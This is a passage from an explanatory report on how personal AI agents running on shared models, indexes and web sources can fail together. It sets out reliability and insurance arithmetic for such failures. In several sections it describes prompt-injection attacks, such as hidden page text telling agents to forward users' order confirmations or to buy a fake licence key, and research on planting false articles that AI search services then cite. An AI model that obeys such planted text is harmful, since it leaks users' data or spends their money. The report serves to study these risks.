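# Common-mode failures when millions of personal AI agents read the same sources

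## What personal agents share

A personal AI agent is a software system that reads, decides and acts on behalf of one user, with access to some of that user's accounts or data. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, it can also send an email or book a table. In early 2026 the people using personal agents were mostly hobbyists with a spare computer. By the autumn large companies were offering them to the general public. Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September, and OpenAI followed on 29 September with Dots, which work inside ChatGPT.

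Personal agents work for different people, with different mail and bank balances, but many of them run on the same few models, look things up in the same places and act through the same services. One fault in something they share can cause a common-mode failure, in which many agents fail in the same way at about the same time. How serious that risk is depends a good deal on what the agents share.

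### The parts of an agent

A personal agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. By itself the model cannot open a web page or send money. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes two layers of ordinary software that turn it into an agent, the harness and the scaffold. The harness runs the model in a loop, which the paper's definition of an agent requires. The model produces a plan and then requests an action, and the harness carries out the action and returns the result to the model as more text, repeating until the task is complete. The scaffold supplies the tools for those actions, such as a browser or a connection to the user's mailbox.

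The remaining parts are simple, at least in OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks in February 2026 and described the setup in *Agents of Chaos*. The owner picks a language model. Text files hold the agent's instructions, its persona and some facts about its owner, and OpenClaw copies those files into the model's input at every turn. The agent's memory is also text, kept as long-term notes and a daily log. The agent can edit all of these files, including its own instructions.

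Owners can extend an agent by installing skills, which are add-ons that give it instructions or tools for a task and often come from a public registry. *Your AI agent will run your errands* (MK, 2026) describes how Danny John Kurian, an IT consultant in Bengaluru, uses OpenClaw. He has one module that summarises the previous day's important email and another that vacuums particular rooms of his home. He is building a third to track his groceries and their expiry dates.

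Agents also need something to start them when their owner hasn't sent a message. OpenClaw has a timer that starts the agent every 30 minutes by default to work through a checklist. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents rarely used this to pursue tasks independently, and mostly asked their owners for detailed instructions. Dots are meant to do more on their own. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* that a Dot with no assigned task looks for ways to help, but has read-only access to the owner's connected apps while it does so.

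Finally, some of what an agent reads, like its owner's mail, reaches only that agent. Much of the rest comes from shared sources: pages, feeds, indexes or databases that many agents read.

### One request, from reading to action

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published on 2 December 2026, gives an everyday example. The agent notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. An agent built like OpenClaw would do this roughly as follows.

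The timer fires. The harness assembles the model's input from the instruction files, the checklist and the notes in memory, one of which records the purchase and the price. The model outputs a request to search for the current price. The harness passes the query to a search service and adds the results to the input. The model then outputs a request to open the shop's page, a tool fetches it, and the harness adds its text to the input. The price is lower than the user paid, so on the next turn of the loop the agent fetches the price-match policy, and on the turn after that it drafts the refund request. The harness pauses for approval. The user taps "yes", a tool submits the form, and the agent writes a line in its memory so that it does not request the same refund tomorrow.

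When Shapira and colleagues told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, it kept answering messages it had already answered, because nobody had told it when to stop.

Only the purchase record, the approval and perhaps some preferences in this chain belong to the individual user. Thousands of people may have bought the same television, and their agents could all send nearly the same query and read the same policy page. If that page were wrong about the deadline, they would all miss the correct deadline.

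The chain also has a security problem, because the model receives the shop's page in the same stream of text as the user's instructions and can't reliably keep the two apart. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by placing text in material that an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. For example, a hidden line in the price-match policy could tell every visiting agent to forward its user's order confirmations to a stranger. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes the same pattern, in which a user asks an AI for help with a task and the AI opens a website where an attacker has left a prompt. OpenAI also counts prompt injection among the most significant risks to the browser agent in its Atlas browser.

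### The layers at which agents are the same

The most obvious thing agents share is the model. Muse Spark powers Muse, and at launch GPT-6 Astra powered Dots. A user's instruction file changes the model's input but not the model, so two Muse users whose files specify very different personalities still depend on the same reading ability and blind spots. Reid and colleagues point out that when many agents run from a single specification, one flaw can recur identically in all of them, which has no equivalent in a workforce of people who think independently. A year earlier, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) had named this result "monoculture collapse". A monoculture is a population in which most members run the same or nearly the same system.

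Agents that run on different models may still share a provider, the company that trains and supplies those models, and with it a training method, a set of safety rules and an update schedule. For example, after OpenAI's automated testing found a new class of prompt-injection attacks, OpenAI shipped an update to Atlas's browser agent that included a newly trained model. The update was presumably an improvement, but a mistake would have spread in the same way.

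Agents can also share a search index, the stored catalogue of pages that a search engine consults. Two agents with different models can query the same index and receive the same results in the same order. Agents that use different indexes may still reach the same source, such as a bank's own notice or a news agency's report, and some sites appear in AI answers far more often than others.

Agents that run on different models can still depend on the same skills and other tools. Shapira and colleagues ran agents on two unrelated models, Claude Opus and Kimi K2.5, but all of the agents used OpenClaw. In the first phase of the experiment, their scheduled tasks often failed to run, and an upgrade of OpenClaw on 10 February resolved the errors. Counting the models would not have revealed that shared dependence. The commercial agents also connect to shared services. OpenAI's plugins give access to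 more than 4,000 apps, and Muse can pay through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe.

Of the layers that personal agents share, the cloud service comes closest to keeping them separate. Albergotti (2026), in *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*, likens Muse to a computer on Meta's servers that can control a user's email and calendar on command, and each user gets a separate one. Meta promises in *Introducing Muse* that no other person's agent can reach it. This protects against one agent tampering with another, but the agents still run the same software and all need Meta's servers to be running.

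Users of the same product also share its safety checks. On each Muse machine, a second agent called the Sentinel must approve anything that Muse sends to the internet. Dots have an automatic review for actions that could involve a user's accounts or share information, and a monitoring system that can pause or stop an agent. If one of these checks had a gap, every user of that product would have the same gap.

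| | Muse | Dots | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Muse Spark | GPT-6 Astra at launch | The owner's choice |
| Where it runs | A separate computer in Meta's cloud for each user | A separate cloud computer for each agent; the owner's laptop with permission | The owner's device or a rented server |
| Tools | Browser, connected apps, Link for payment | More than 4,000 apps through plugins | Files, programs, messaging, skills |
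| Check before a risky action | Sentinel, then the user's approval | Automatic review and monitoring | Depends on the owner's settings |

OpenClaw is the diverse option in some respects, but an owner who runs it at home and chooses Claude as the model still depends on Anthropic, which makes Claude, for every turn of the agent's loop.

### How many agents, and how few providers

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that Muse had reached more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada by 21 October 2026 (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). The best available guide to how widely Dots are used is the number of people who could have one. OpenAI now offers them worldwide on its Plus, Pro and Business plans and switches them on by default for Enterprise customers. ChatGPT has over 100 million paying subscribers, including business seats, and about 1.2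 billion weekly users, according to Faisal (2026) in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. OpenClaw had millions of installations within days of becoming popular in late January, according to *Agents Unleashed*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, gathered 2.6 million registered agents in its first weeks, though one person can register several.

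Few providers account for these numbers. Moore (2026) compared the three leading assistants in *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps*, a survey for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In August ChatGPT had about twice as many web visits as Google's Gemini and six times as many as Claude. On phones it had 2.5 times Gemini's monthly users and 14 times Claude's. If nobody used more than one of the three, those phone figures would give ChatGPT about 68 per cent of their combined users, Gemini 27 per cent and Claude 5 per cent. Two users picked at random would then have the same provider about 54 per cent of the time. This is a rough estimate, because some people use more than one assistant and the figures cover the assistants as a whole, not just their agents. It still suggests that a fault at the largest provider could reach more than half of this market at once.

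However, far fewer people let an agent act for them than have an account. TechSpot's *Uber, DoorDash, and Airbnb reveal how few people are actually using AI* (2026) reports that AI agents placed four rides and 500 food orders with Uber in the week of Halloween, out of around 320 million trips and orders. It also reports that agents had brought the delivery company DoorDash several hundred orders in total since they became available. Companies may miss some agents that click through an ordinary website as a person would, but they are unlikely to miss millions. General use of AI is also limited. Moore found that a quarter of American consumers use AI daily and that 4.5 per cent had a paid personal subscription to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in August.

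As of December 2026, there are certainly millions of personal agents, and they seem to do far more reading than buying. A failure across many agents today would therefore be more likely to cause bad advice or a data leak than a rush of transactions. That could change quickly, since users can widen an agent's permissions without installing anything new.

### A notice about Bank X

An imaginary case helps distinguish the different kinds of failure. Suppose one million people hold deposits at Bank X, and each has given a personal agent permission to move the money if it is at risk. One million is a tenth of the number of Muse accounts Zuckerberg reported. The permission is less realistic than the number, because Muse asks its user before making a purchase and hardly anyone yet lets an agent order dinner.

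Suppose a million personal agents follow the same news source, and it reports that Bank X is in trouble. If each agent checks for news every 30 minutes, OpenClaw's default interval, and the checks are evenly spread, about 550 agents read the report each second, and all of them have read it within half an hour. If each then moves $5,000 out of the bank, Bank X loses $5 billion in deposits.

The bank would see much the same thing, a flood of withdrawals, in each of the following versions. They are nevertheless different failures.

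1. The notice is false, and the agents read it correctly and act on it, so the fault lies in a source that they share.
2. The notice is harmless but the model misreads it as a warning, so the fault lies in the model and reaches the agents that run on it.
3. The notice is harmless and the model would have read it correctly, but somebody has altered the tool that fetches it, so the fault lies between the page and the model.
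4. The notice is true and every agent makes a sensible decision for its own user, but a million sensible withdrawals at once bring down a bank that might have survived a slower outflow.
5. Most of the agents never see the notice and hear of it only from other agents, so the belief spreads from one to the next instead of reaching them all from one place.

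## What makes a failure common-mode

Engineers studied joint failures in nuclear power plants long before personal AI agents existed. A plant has several pumps for the same job so that if one fails, another can take over, but this doesn't help if they all fail together. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992), most safety assessments of that period found that joint failures contributed significantly to the risk of core damage. The engineers' definitions and arithmetic apply fairly well to agents.

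### A root cause and a coupling factor

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System*, published in 2007, gives four criteria for a common-cause failure:

1. Two or more components fail, work badly, or have a defect that would have made them fail if the plant had needed them.
2. They do so close enough together in time to put the system's task in doubt.
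3. They have a single shared cause and a coupling mechanism through which it reaches all of them.
4. The failures lie inside the boundary that the analyst has drawn around each component.

The third criterion separates why one component failed from why several did. The Commission's example is a pair of pressure relief valves that did not open because somebody had set their opening pressure too high. The mistaken setting is the root cause, and the coupling factor is whatever applied it to both valves, such as a single written procedure. In the lecture slides *Common Cause Failures*, Rausand describes looking for coupling factors as looking for similarities, such as the same design, software, staff, procedures and location. For personal agents, the list would include the same model, search index, skill and web page.

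Root causes and coupling factors need different remedies. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission points out that defences against root causes make each component more reliable without necessarily reducing the share of failures that affect several components together. If a provider halves how often its model misreads bank notices, each agent using that model makes half as many of these mistakes, but the agents still tend to misread the same notices.

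Failures can meet the timing criterion without being simultaneous. Rausand describes a room of gas detectors that are all damaged by humidity but fail at long intervals. If somebody tests them often and replaces the first one to break, the room always has working detectors. For personal agents, a sensible window is the time people need to notice the first failures and correct the cause. In the Bank X example, every agent reads the notice within half an hour, which is probably too short for the bank to publish a correction and the agents to read it.

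The first criterion covers defects that have not yet done any harm, which are common in software. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) describes a software failure as a hidden defect plus a trigger, the operating condition that activates it. Copies of the same program contain the same defect, so they fail together when they meet the same trigger, but only some fail if their conditions differ. Millions of personal agents could therefore have the same defect for months without anyone noticing, until a page that triggers it becomes popular.

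### Common cause and common mode

Engineers distinguish common-cause from common-mode failures, though not consistently. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, defines both terms in its online vocabulary, Electropedia. The 2015 entry defines *common cause failures* as failures of several items, otherwise considered independent, that result from a single cause. The 2024 entry defines *common mode failures* as failures of several items in the same way, possibly for different reasons.

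An update that makes some agents crash and others send duplicate emails produces a common-cause failure but not a common-mode one. If thousands of agents miss a refund deadline, some because of a wrong date on a page and others because of a broken timer, the failure is common-mode under the 2024 definition, even though no single repair would prevent it.

Electropedia's *common mode failure* (2014), from its vocabulary for nuclear instruments, requires that the failures happen in the same manner and have a single cause. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission considers "common-mode" imprecise because it describes the usual symptom but not the cause. The stricter nuclear definition is more useful for personal agents. People can work out what to repair by finding the single cause, and the failures can overwhelm one bank or one shop because they are alike.

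### Testing the Bank X cases

Three other things can look like a common-mode failure from outside.

Failures are common-mode if one repair would have prevented them all. Agents can also fail on the same day by coincidence. If each of a million agents independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given day, about a thousand will fail every day, so a thousand failures on the same day are no evidence of a shared cause.

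In a cascade, one failure causes the next. The Commission gives the example of a valve that fails to open and starves a pump, which may then suffer lasting damage. An ISO definition in *Common Cause Failure*, an entry in the drilling industry glossary IADC Lexicon, excludes cascades by requiring failures that "are not consequences of each other". For an agent, the test is whether it would still have failed if there had been no other agents.

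Congestion falls outside all these definitions because no component fails. Each agent does something sensible, and the harm comes from many agents doing it at once. The test for distinguishing congestion from a common-mode failure is whether the action would have been a mistake if only one agent had taken it.

| What happens at Bank X | A mistake if only one agent did it? | Would an agent do it with no others around? | Would one repair prevent it? | Kind of failure |
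|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents correctly read a false notice | Yes | Yes | Yes, correct the notice | Common-mode |
| The model misreads a harmless notice | Yes | Yes | Yes, fix the model | Common-mode |
| Somebody has altered the tool that fetches the notice | Yes | Yes | Yes, restore the tool | Common-mode |
| Agents withdraw money after a true notice | No | Yes | No, there is no error to repair | Congestion |
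| Agents hear a false rumour from other agents | Yes | No | Only before it spreads | Cascade |
| Agents move money on the same day because of unrelated errors | Yes | Yes | No | Coincidence |

This report counts the false notice and the altered tool as common-mode failures, though a nuclear analyst might object. If several pumps stop because the power is out, the Commission's method shows their dependence on the power supply separately in a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure. Counting the outage again as a common-cause failure would count the same event twice. A false notice is roughly like the outage, since the agents work properly and their input is bad. But personal agents have no fault tree in which to record their dependence on a news site, so leaving these cases out would mean not counting them at all.

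Real events can also belong to more than one kind. Some agents might read a false notice directly and pass it on to others, and their withdrawals might put the bank in genuine trouble, which would make further withdrawals sensible.

### The beta-factor model

The simplest way to put numbers on joint failure is the beta-factor model, which *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) credits to Fleming and describes as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems. Let Q be the probability that a component fails in a given period. The model splits Q into two parts:

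- independent failures, with probability (1 − β)Q, which affect one component;
- common-cause failures, with probability βQ, which affect every component in the group.

β is thus the fraction of a component's failures that it shares with all the others. When β is 0 the components fail independently, and when β is 1 they only ever fail together.

Suppose each of a million personal agents fails with probability 0.001 a day, and β, the fraction of that probability due to a common cause, is 0.1. The independent part is 0.0009, so about 900 agents fail on an ordinary day. The common part is 0.0001, so all million fail together on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Averaged over many days, these joint failures add 100 failures a day, which brings the expected total to about 1,000, the same as if the agents were independent. Somebody who watched only the ordinary days would see slightly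 fewer failures than expected from independent agents, and might reasonably conclude that nothing was wrong.

Correlation affects backups more directly. Suppose three automatic checkers examine every payment, and each misses a fraudulent one with probability 0.001. If their misses were independent, all three would miss it with probability 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion. With β at 0.1, they share a blind spot with probability 0.0001, so all three miss about one fraudulent payment in 10,000, which is 100,000 times as many. Adding three more checkers of the same kind would barely help, since all six would share the blind spot.

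A β of 0.1 is on the high side for hardware. Rausand describes the IEC 61508 checklist, which has about 40 questions on matters such as physical separation and staff training. It gives a β between 0.005 and 0.05 for the logic units of a safety system and between 0.01 and 0.1 for sensors and final elements such as valves. The IAEA suggests 0.1 as a presumably conservative value for a first screening. These values may not suit identical software, because every copy has every defect. Shorthill and colleagues expected joint failures to make up a significant portion of software failures in systems with little diversity, and widened the permitted range of β to 0.001–0.999. For personal agents on one model, 0.1 could easily be too low. With a β of 0.5, all million agents would fail together about once in five and a half years.

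The beta-factor model is also crude because, as Rausand notes, a failure in it affects either one component or the whole group. Shorthill and colleagues used Kančev and Čepin's modified version, which puts each component in several groups and gives each group its own β. An agent could belong to one group with everybody who uses its AI model and to another with everybody who reads the same news site. A fault in the AI model would not affect agents that read the same site but use other models. The basic version is still good enough to show how joint failures can become more common without changing the average.

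### Why a million agents can average out like twenty

Whether errors cancel out in a large population of agents depends on the error correlation, ρ, which ranges from 0 when two agents' errors are unrelated to 1 when they are identical.

Suppose N agents each estimate the same quantity, and each agent's error has variance σ², the average squared size of the error around its mean. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, each pair has covariance ρσ². The variance of the sum contains one variance for each agent and one covariance for each ordered pair of agents:

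Variance of the sum = Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²

The average is the sum divided by N, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by N²:

Variance of the average = σ²/N + (N − 1)ρσ²/N = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks towards zero as N grows, but the second, ρσ², does not depend on N. This correlation floor is the part of the average error that adding more agents can't remove because the agents share it.

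The same formula gives an effective number of agents. The average of n independent agents has variance σ²/n. Setting this equal to the variance above and solving for n gives:

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With a million agents and ρ at 0.05, n is about 20. A hundred agents already give an n of about 17, so the other 999,900 add only about three. If each agent valued a used car with a typical error of $1,000, the average of a million independent estimates would typically be off by about $1. With ρ at 0.05, it would typically be off by about $224, and adding more agents would barely reduce that.

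This also applies to failures if a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0. When failures are rare, ρ is almost equal to β. In the earlier example of a million agents with a mean of 1,000 failures a day, the standard deviation is about 32 if the agents fail independently and about 10,000 if β is 0.1. The variance doesn't show how often all the agents fail at once, though. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that language models all failed on the same mathematics problem more often than would be expected from the correlations between pairs.

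### When equal averages do unequal harm

If a million correlated agents fail no more often on average than a million independent ones, why should anyone mind the correlation?

Losses can grow faster than the number of agents hit. If 1,000 agents mistakenly withdraw $5,000 each from Bank X, the bank loses $5 million in deposits, which it can replace. If a million do, it loses $5 billion and may close, which also hurts depositors who have no agent. As a rough illustration, suppose harm grows with the square of the number of agents hit. With β at 0.1, expected daily harm is then about 100 times what it would be if failures were independent, although the expected number of failures is the same.

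Repair capacity is also limited. Suppose a provider's support staff can handle 5,000 cases a day. On an ordinary day they clear all 900. After a joint failure they would need 200 days to clear the million cases, even if no new ones came in. Users at the back of the queue would wait months for a repair, so the same fault would harm them far more than it would harm the victim of an ordinary failure.

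Correlation also makes agreement misleading, because extra approvals add less evidence than a user is likely to assume. If we assume for simplicity that the three payment checkers always approve honest payments, one approval multiplies the odds that a payment is honest by 1,000. Three independent approvals would multiply the odds by a billion. With β at 0.1, three approvals multiply them by only about 10,000, so the second and third checkers together contribute a factor of ten.

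*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies the same split between shared and independent failures to three language-model agents that decide by majority vote. It notes that even agents on different base models typically share a prompt template, a source of evidence and much of their training data. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that debate among agents does not remove a common-mode failure if they all read the same faulty material. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites work by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues in which polling models with correlated errors could even amplify a shared misconception. If a million agents report that Bank X is in trouble, they may all be relying on the same page.

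### What insurers do about it

Insurers depend on losses averaging out, so they have to price correlation. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) cites work by Böhme, Schwartz and others that extends insurance theory to digital losses, which are correlated and have few past incidents to learn from. The variance formula shows why correlated losses are hard to insure.

A hypothetical insurer has 10,000 policies, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of a $1 million claim. Expected claims are $100 million a year, or $10,000 per policy. The standard deviation of total claims is about $10 million if claims are independent, and about $223 million if the correlation between any two policies is ρ = 0.05. The insurer holds three standard deviations as capital, and its investors want a 10 per cent return on it. That return adds about $300 to the price of each policy if claims are independent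 and about $6,700 if they are correlated. Selling ten times as many policies would cut the $300 to less than $100 but leave the $6,700 almost unchanged, because nearly all of the $6,700 comes from correlated risk, which doesn't shrink per policy as the insurer sells more.

An insurer can limit its exposure to hurricanes by also selling policies far from the coast, but this does little to protect it against a fault in an AI model. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) describes how one change in a model's behaviour, or one security hole in the systems that run it, would simultaneously affect everyone who had deployed the model. Such a failure would also have no outside trigger like a storm and no obvious scale of severity.

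In late 2025 the insurers AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from corporate policies. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, citing the Financial Times, reports that one exclusion proposed by WR Berkley would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions immediately. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring agent, but not an upstream failure that caused a thousand losses at once.

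This is not conclusive evidence about correlation, because insurers also have other reasons to avoid AI. Mosaic, a specialist insurer, called the outputs of language models "a black box", which would be a good reason to refuse even an isolated risk. Chubb's choice is stronger evidence, because it agreed to cover certain AI incidents but excluded events that could cause widespread incidents simultaneously.

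The insurance market has moved further in 2026, though unevenly. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI. By November, AI exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

There is still little sign of the feared losses. Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, spoke of "very limited claim activity to date" and said the industry still needed to understand how AI risks aggregate. Marsh makes money by arranging cover, so Doyle has a reason to oppose broad exclusions. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which argues that insurers must address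 correlated losses, also describes the present risk as low or manageable. It predicts that this will change quickly as businesses come to depend on a few model providers.

A short claims record is weak evidence either way. In the worked example above, 27 years could easily pass without a joint failure.

### Is one bad day better than a thousand small failures?

Some people might prefer the joint failure. Scattered failures happen every day, and each victim has to discover the problem and argue with the provider alone. A failure that hits a million people makes the news, and a single repair can end it. If β were 1, all million agents in the example would work on 999 days out of 1,000. For a user who cares only about their own agent, β makes no difference, because that agent fails with probability 0.001 a day either way. The exception is a joint failure that also brings down the user's bank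 or delays the repair.

Sharing may also make failures rarer. The beta-factor model holds the total failure rate fixed as β varies, so any reduction in joint failures produces more independent ones, which Rausand criticises as strange behaviour. In practice the total could rise or fall. A model that a large company tests on millions of people's problems may well be more reliable than anything a small company could offer. Suppose a million agents switched to one shared model, which cut each agent's probability of failure from 0.001 a day to 0.0001 but made them all fail together. Expected failures would fall from 1,000 a day to 100. Expected harm would also fall tenfold if it is proportional to the number of agents hit, but would rise about 100-fold if it grows with the square of the number hit at once.

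So the objection holds when each additional failure does no more harm than the last, the damage is reversible, and there is enough capacity to repair it. Suppose a bug made every agent overpay by $20 for a television on the same day. The company responsible could find the bug once and refund everyone automatically, which might well be better than years of scattered overcharging that nobody noticed. The false notice about Bank X is different because a million withdrawals could close the bank within half an hour, and correcting the notice the next day would not reopen it.

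## Poisoned and mistaken sources that many agents read

A false notice about Bank X does no harm if no agent reads it, and most web pages never reach a million agents. To reach that many, a page has to enter a search index, rank well enough for a search service to return it, and get through a fetching tool into the model's input.

### From publication to action

The first step, publication, is easy and inexpensive. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested 22 websites that AI search services often cite, including Reddit, Medium and the Chinese portal Sohu. Fifteen had low or medium barriers for newcomers both to open an account and to post. The researchers also paid a marketing vendor $14 to publicise a research topic they had invented. The vendor put up 13 posts within 28 minutes, and within another hour Doubao, a Chinese AI assistant, cited one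 of them in an answer.

Next, a crawler, a program that follows links and copies what it finds, saves the page in a search index. In Liu and colleagues' main experiments, the services that cited the test posts took between 24 hours and more than five days to do so. Deleting a page doesn't immediately remove it from their answers, probably because they work from stored copies. The researchers deleted all their posts after 11 days, and Doubao kept citing some of them for the remaining four days of the experiment.

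When an agent looks something up, the search service collects candidate pages, ranks them and returns a few. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) found that ChatGPT cited an average of 3.4 to 9.2 sources per answer, depending on the type of question, and Perplexity 13.1 to 17.7. A false page presumably influences an answer more when it is one of four sources than when it is one of 17.

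The fetching tool may then give the model the page's full code or only its text. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, asked 13 models to summarise real pages that contained prompt injections. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9 per cent of trials with plain text and 1.1 per cent with the page's code. Plain text omits clues, such as tiny or off-screen lettering, that the instruction was meant to be hidden from people. The code also made some inputs too long for the models, which failed to produce a usable summary in a fifth of those trials, and these failures explain part of the lower rate.

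Finally, the agent acts, possibly before any person has seen what the page claimed, and it may save what it read to its memory.

Users share most of this path. If a search service uses a stored copy of a page, a million agents can act on that page even though the publisher's server sent it only once, to the crawler.

### Instructions, lies and mistakes

A prompt injection, like the hidden line in the price-match policy that told agents to forward order confirmations, works only if the model follows it. A person who saw the line would probably just find it odd.

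Suppose instead that the shop allows 30 days to claim a refund and an attacker changes the deadline on the page to 10. The page would contain no instruction, but an agent that read it perfectly would still get the deadline wrong, as would a careful person. The text would be identical if the shop's staff had accidentally left last year's 10-day deadline on the page, and users would miss the same refunds.

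Prompt injections are the easiest of these to search for. In Khodayari and colleagues' sample, 99 per cent told the model directly to abandon its task, and 54 templates accounted for 95 per cent of cases. The sample is uniform partly because the researchers found the injections by searching for known phrases. False statements have no typical wording. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) gives the example of a network administration document which states that re-entering one's password at a certain outside website is standard procedure. An agent can store this as company policy without disobeying any instruction.

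Another reason honest mistakes are hard to catch is that they often appear on reputable sites, so an agent that avoids suspicious sources will still read them. But the publishers want to correct these mistakes and usually will once somebody complains.

Attackers can also combine a false claim with an instruction. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes a website that posed as software documentation. It falsely claimed that developers needed a $3 licence key to fix an error, and contained hidden instructions for agents to buy one. Even if a filter had removed the instructions, an agent trying to fix the error might still have believed the claim and bought a key.

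### How much do agents read the same sites?

Liu and colleagues put test questions to ten AI search services in March 2026 and collected 17,211 citations. The 20 most-cited sites received 20.5 per cent of the citations on DeepSeek, the least concentrated service, and 70.8 per cent on Baidu's Wenxin. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found less concentration in four services popular in the West, where the top 25 sites received between 15.6 per cent of citations (Copilot) and 31.6 per cent (Perplexity). Between 72 and 88 per cent of the sites in that study were cited no more than twice.

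News seems to be more concentrated, at least for some providers. According to *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), 20 outlets received 67.3 per cent of the news citations by OpenAI's models, compared with 31.9 per cent for Google's and 28.5 per cent for Perplexity's. These figures are more than a year old. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) compared AI citations with ordinary visits to news sites using the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of every outlet's share. This sum is also the probability that two citations, or two visits, picked at random go to the same outlet. AI citations were between 1.23 and 2.08 times as concentrated as visits, so at the top of that range two random AI citations are about twice as likely to share an outlet as two random visits.

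Different services rely on partly different sites. Among the ten services that Liu and colleagues studied, the closest match was between Google's AI search and Grok, which shared eight of their ten most-cited sites. The average overlap between two services' top-20 lists was 0.201 (sites on both lists divided by sites on either), or roughly seven shared sites. Chinese and English services hardly overlapped. Some services also cited their parent company's sites more than other services did. Baidu's Wenxin gave 24.4 per cent of its citations to Baidu's sites, nearly 14 times the share they received from the other services.

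The studies count sites rather than pages because that is practical, so none of these figures gives the probability that a million agents with the same question would open the same page. Two agents that both cite Reddit have probably read different threads, in which case one false post would have reached at most one of them. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* also points out that a cited source does not necessarily influence the answer. When Liu and colleagues planted articles about an invented product, services that had begun citing the articles cited them in 36.4 per cent of answers, but only 4.7 per cent of answers repeated any of the articles' distinctive claims.

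Concentration by site matters most when a fault affects the whole site. Someone who steals an outlet's password can post to all its readers, and a template that displays the wrong date can make thousands of old articles look new.

### New pages, and the dispute over Pravda

Liu and colleagues tested how easily a newcomer can get false pages into the answers of AI search services. They wrote articles about a concept that did not exist and published them on sites that these services often cite. Eight of the ten services cited the articles within a week. After a service first cited them, it cited them in 62.9 per cent of its answers on average, and 32.2 per cent of answers repeated a made-up phrase or figure from the articles. In a second round with ten more invented topics, nine appeared in at least one service's answers.

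The choice of site mattered more than the number of posts. In all five matched comparisons, an article on a frequently cited site showed up before its counterpart on a rarely cited one. The best of the rarely cited sites needed 20 posts to get noticed, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog had no effect within a week.

The topic mattered too. When the researchers wrote about a matter of opinion that people had already discussed widely, only three services cited their articles. The citation rate after first citation was 18.8 per cent, and 3.5 per cent of answers repeated the articles' wording. The obvious explanation is that the articles had to compete with existing material, but the topics differed in other ways, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

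A lack of other sources may also explain why chatbots repeat Russian propaganda, though this is disputed. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims spread by the Pravda network, a group of around 150 websites that republish huge amounts of pro-Kremlin material. The chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time. NewsGuard concluded that the network was successfully feeding propaganda to AI systems, a tactic that others have called "LLM grooming". Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots for *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) and found that about 5 per cent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Pravda sites, mostly on narrow questions that reliable outlets had barely covered. They attributed the references to data voids, which are gaps in coverage that leave a search engine with little else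 to return.

The two percentages don't really conflict, because each depends on the questions asked. NewsGuard asked about claims it already knew the network was pushing, which is a good test of whether a chatbot can be fooled but a poor estimate of how often it is. Liu and colleagues' results favour the data-void account of where the problem arises, since planted articles did far better on topics with little or no other coverage than on heavily covered ones. The results are less reassuring about deliberate attacks, because an attacker can choose a topic with no coverage or invent one.

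Gaps in coverage are also worse for a large population of agents than the average rate suggests. Breaking news starts as a data void. In the first minutes after somebody publishes a false report about Bank X, no reliable page denies it, and a million depositors' agents would be searching for the bank's name in those same minutes.

### United Airlines and the Associated Press

Two stock market episodes show what can happen in those first minutes.

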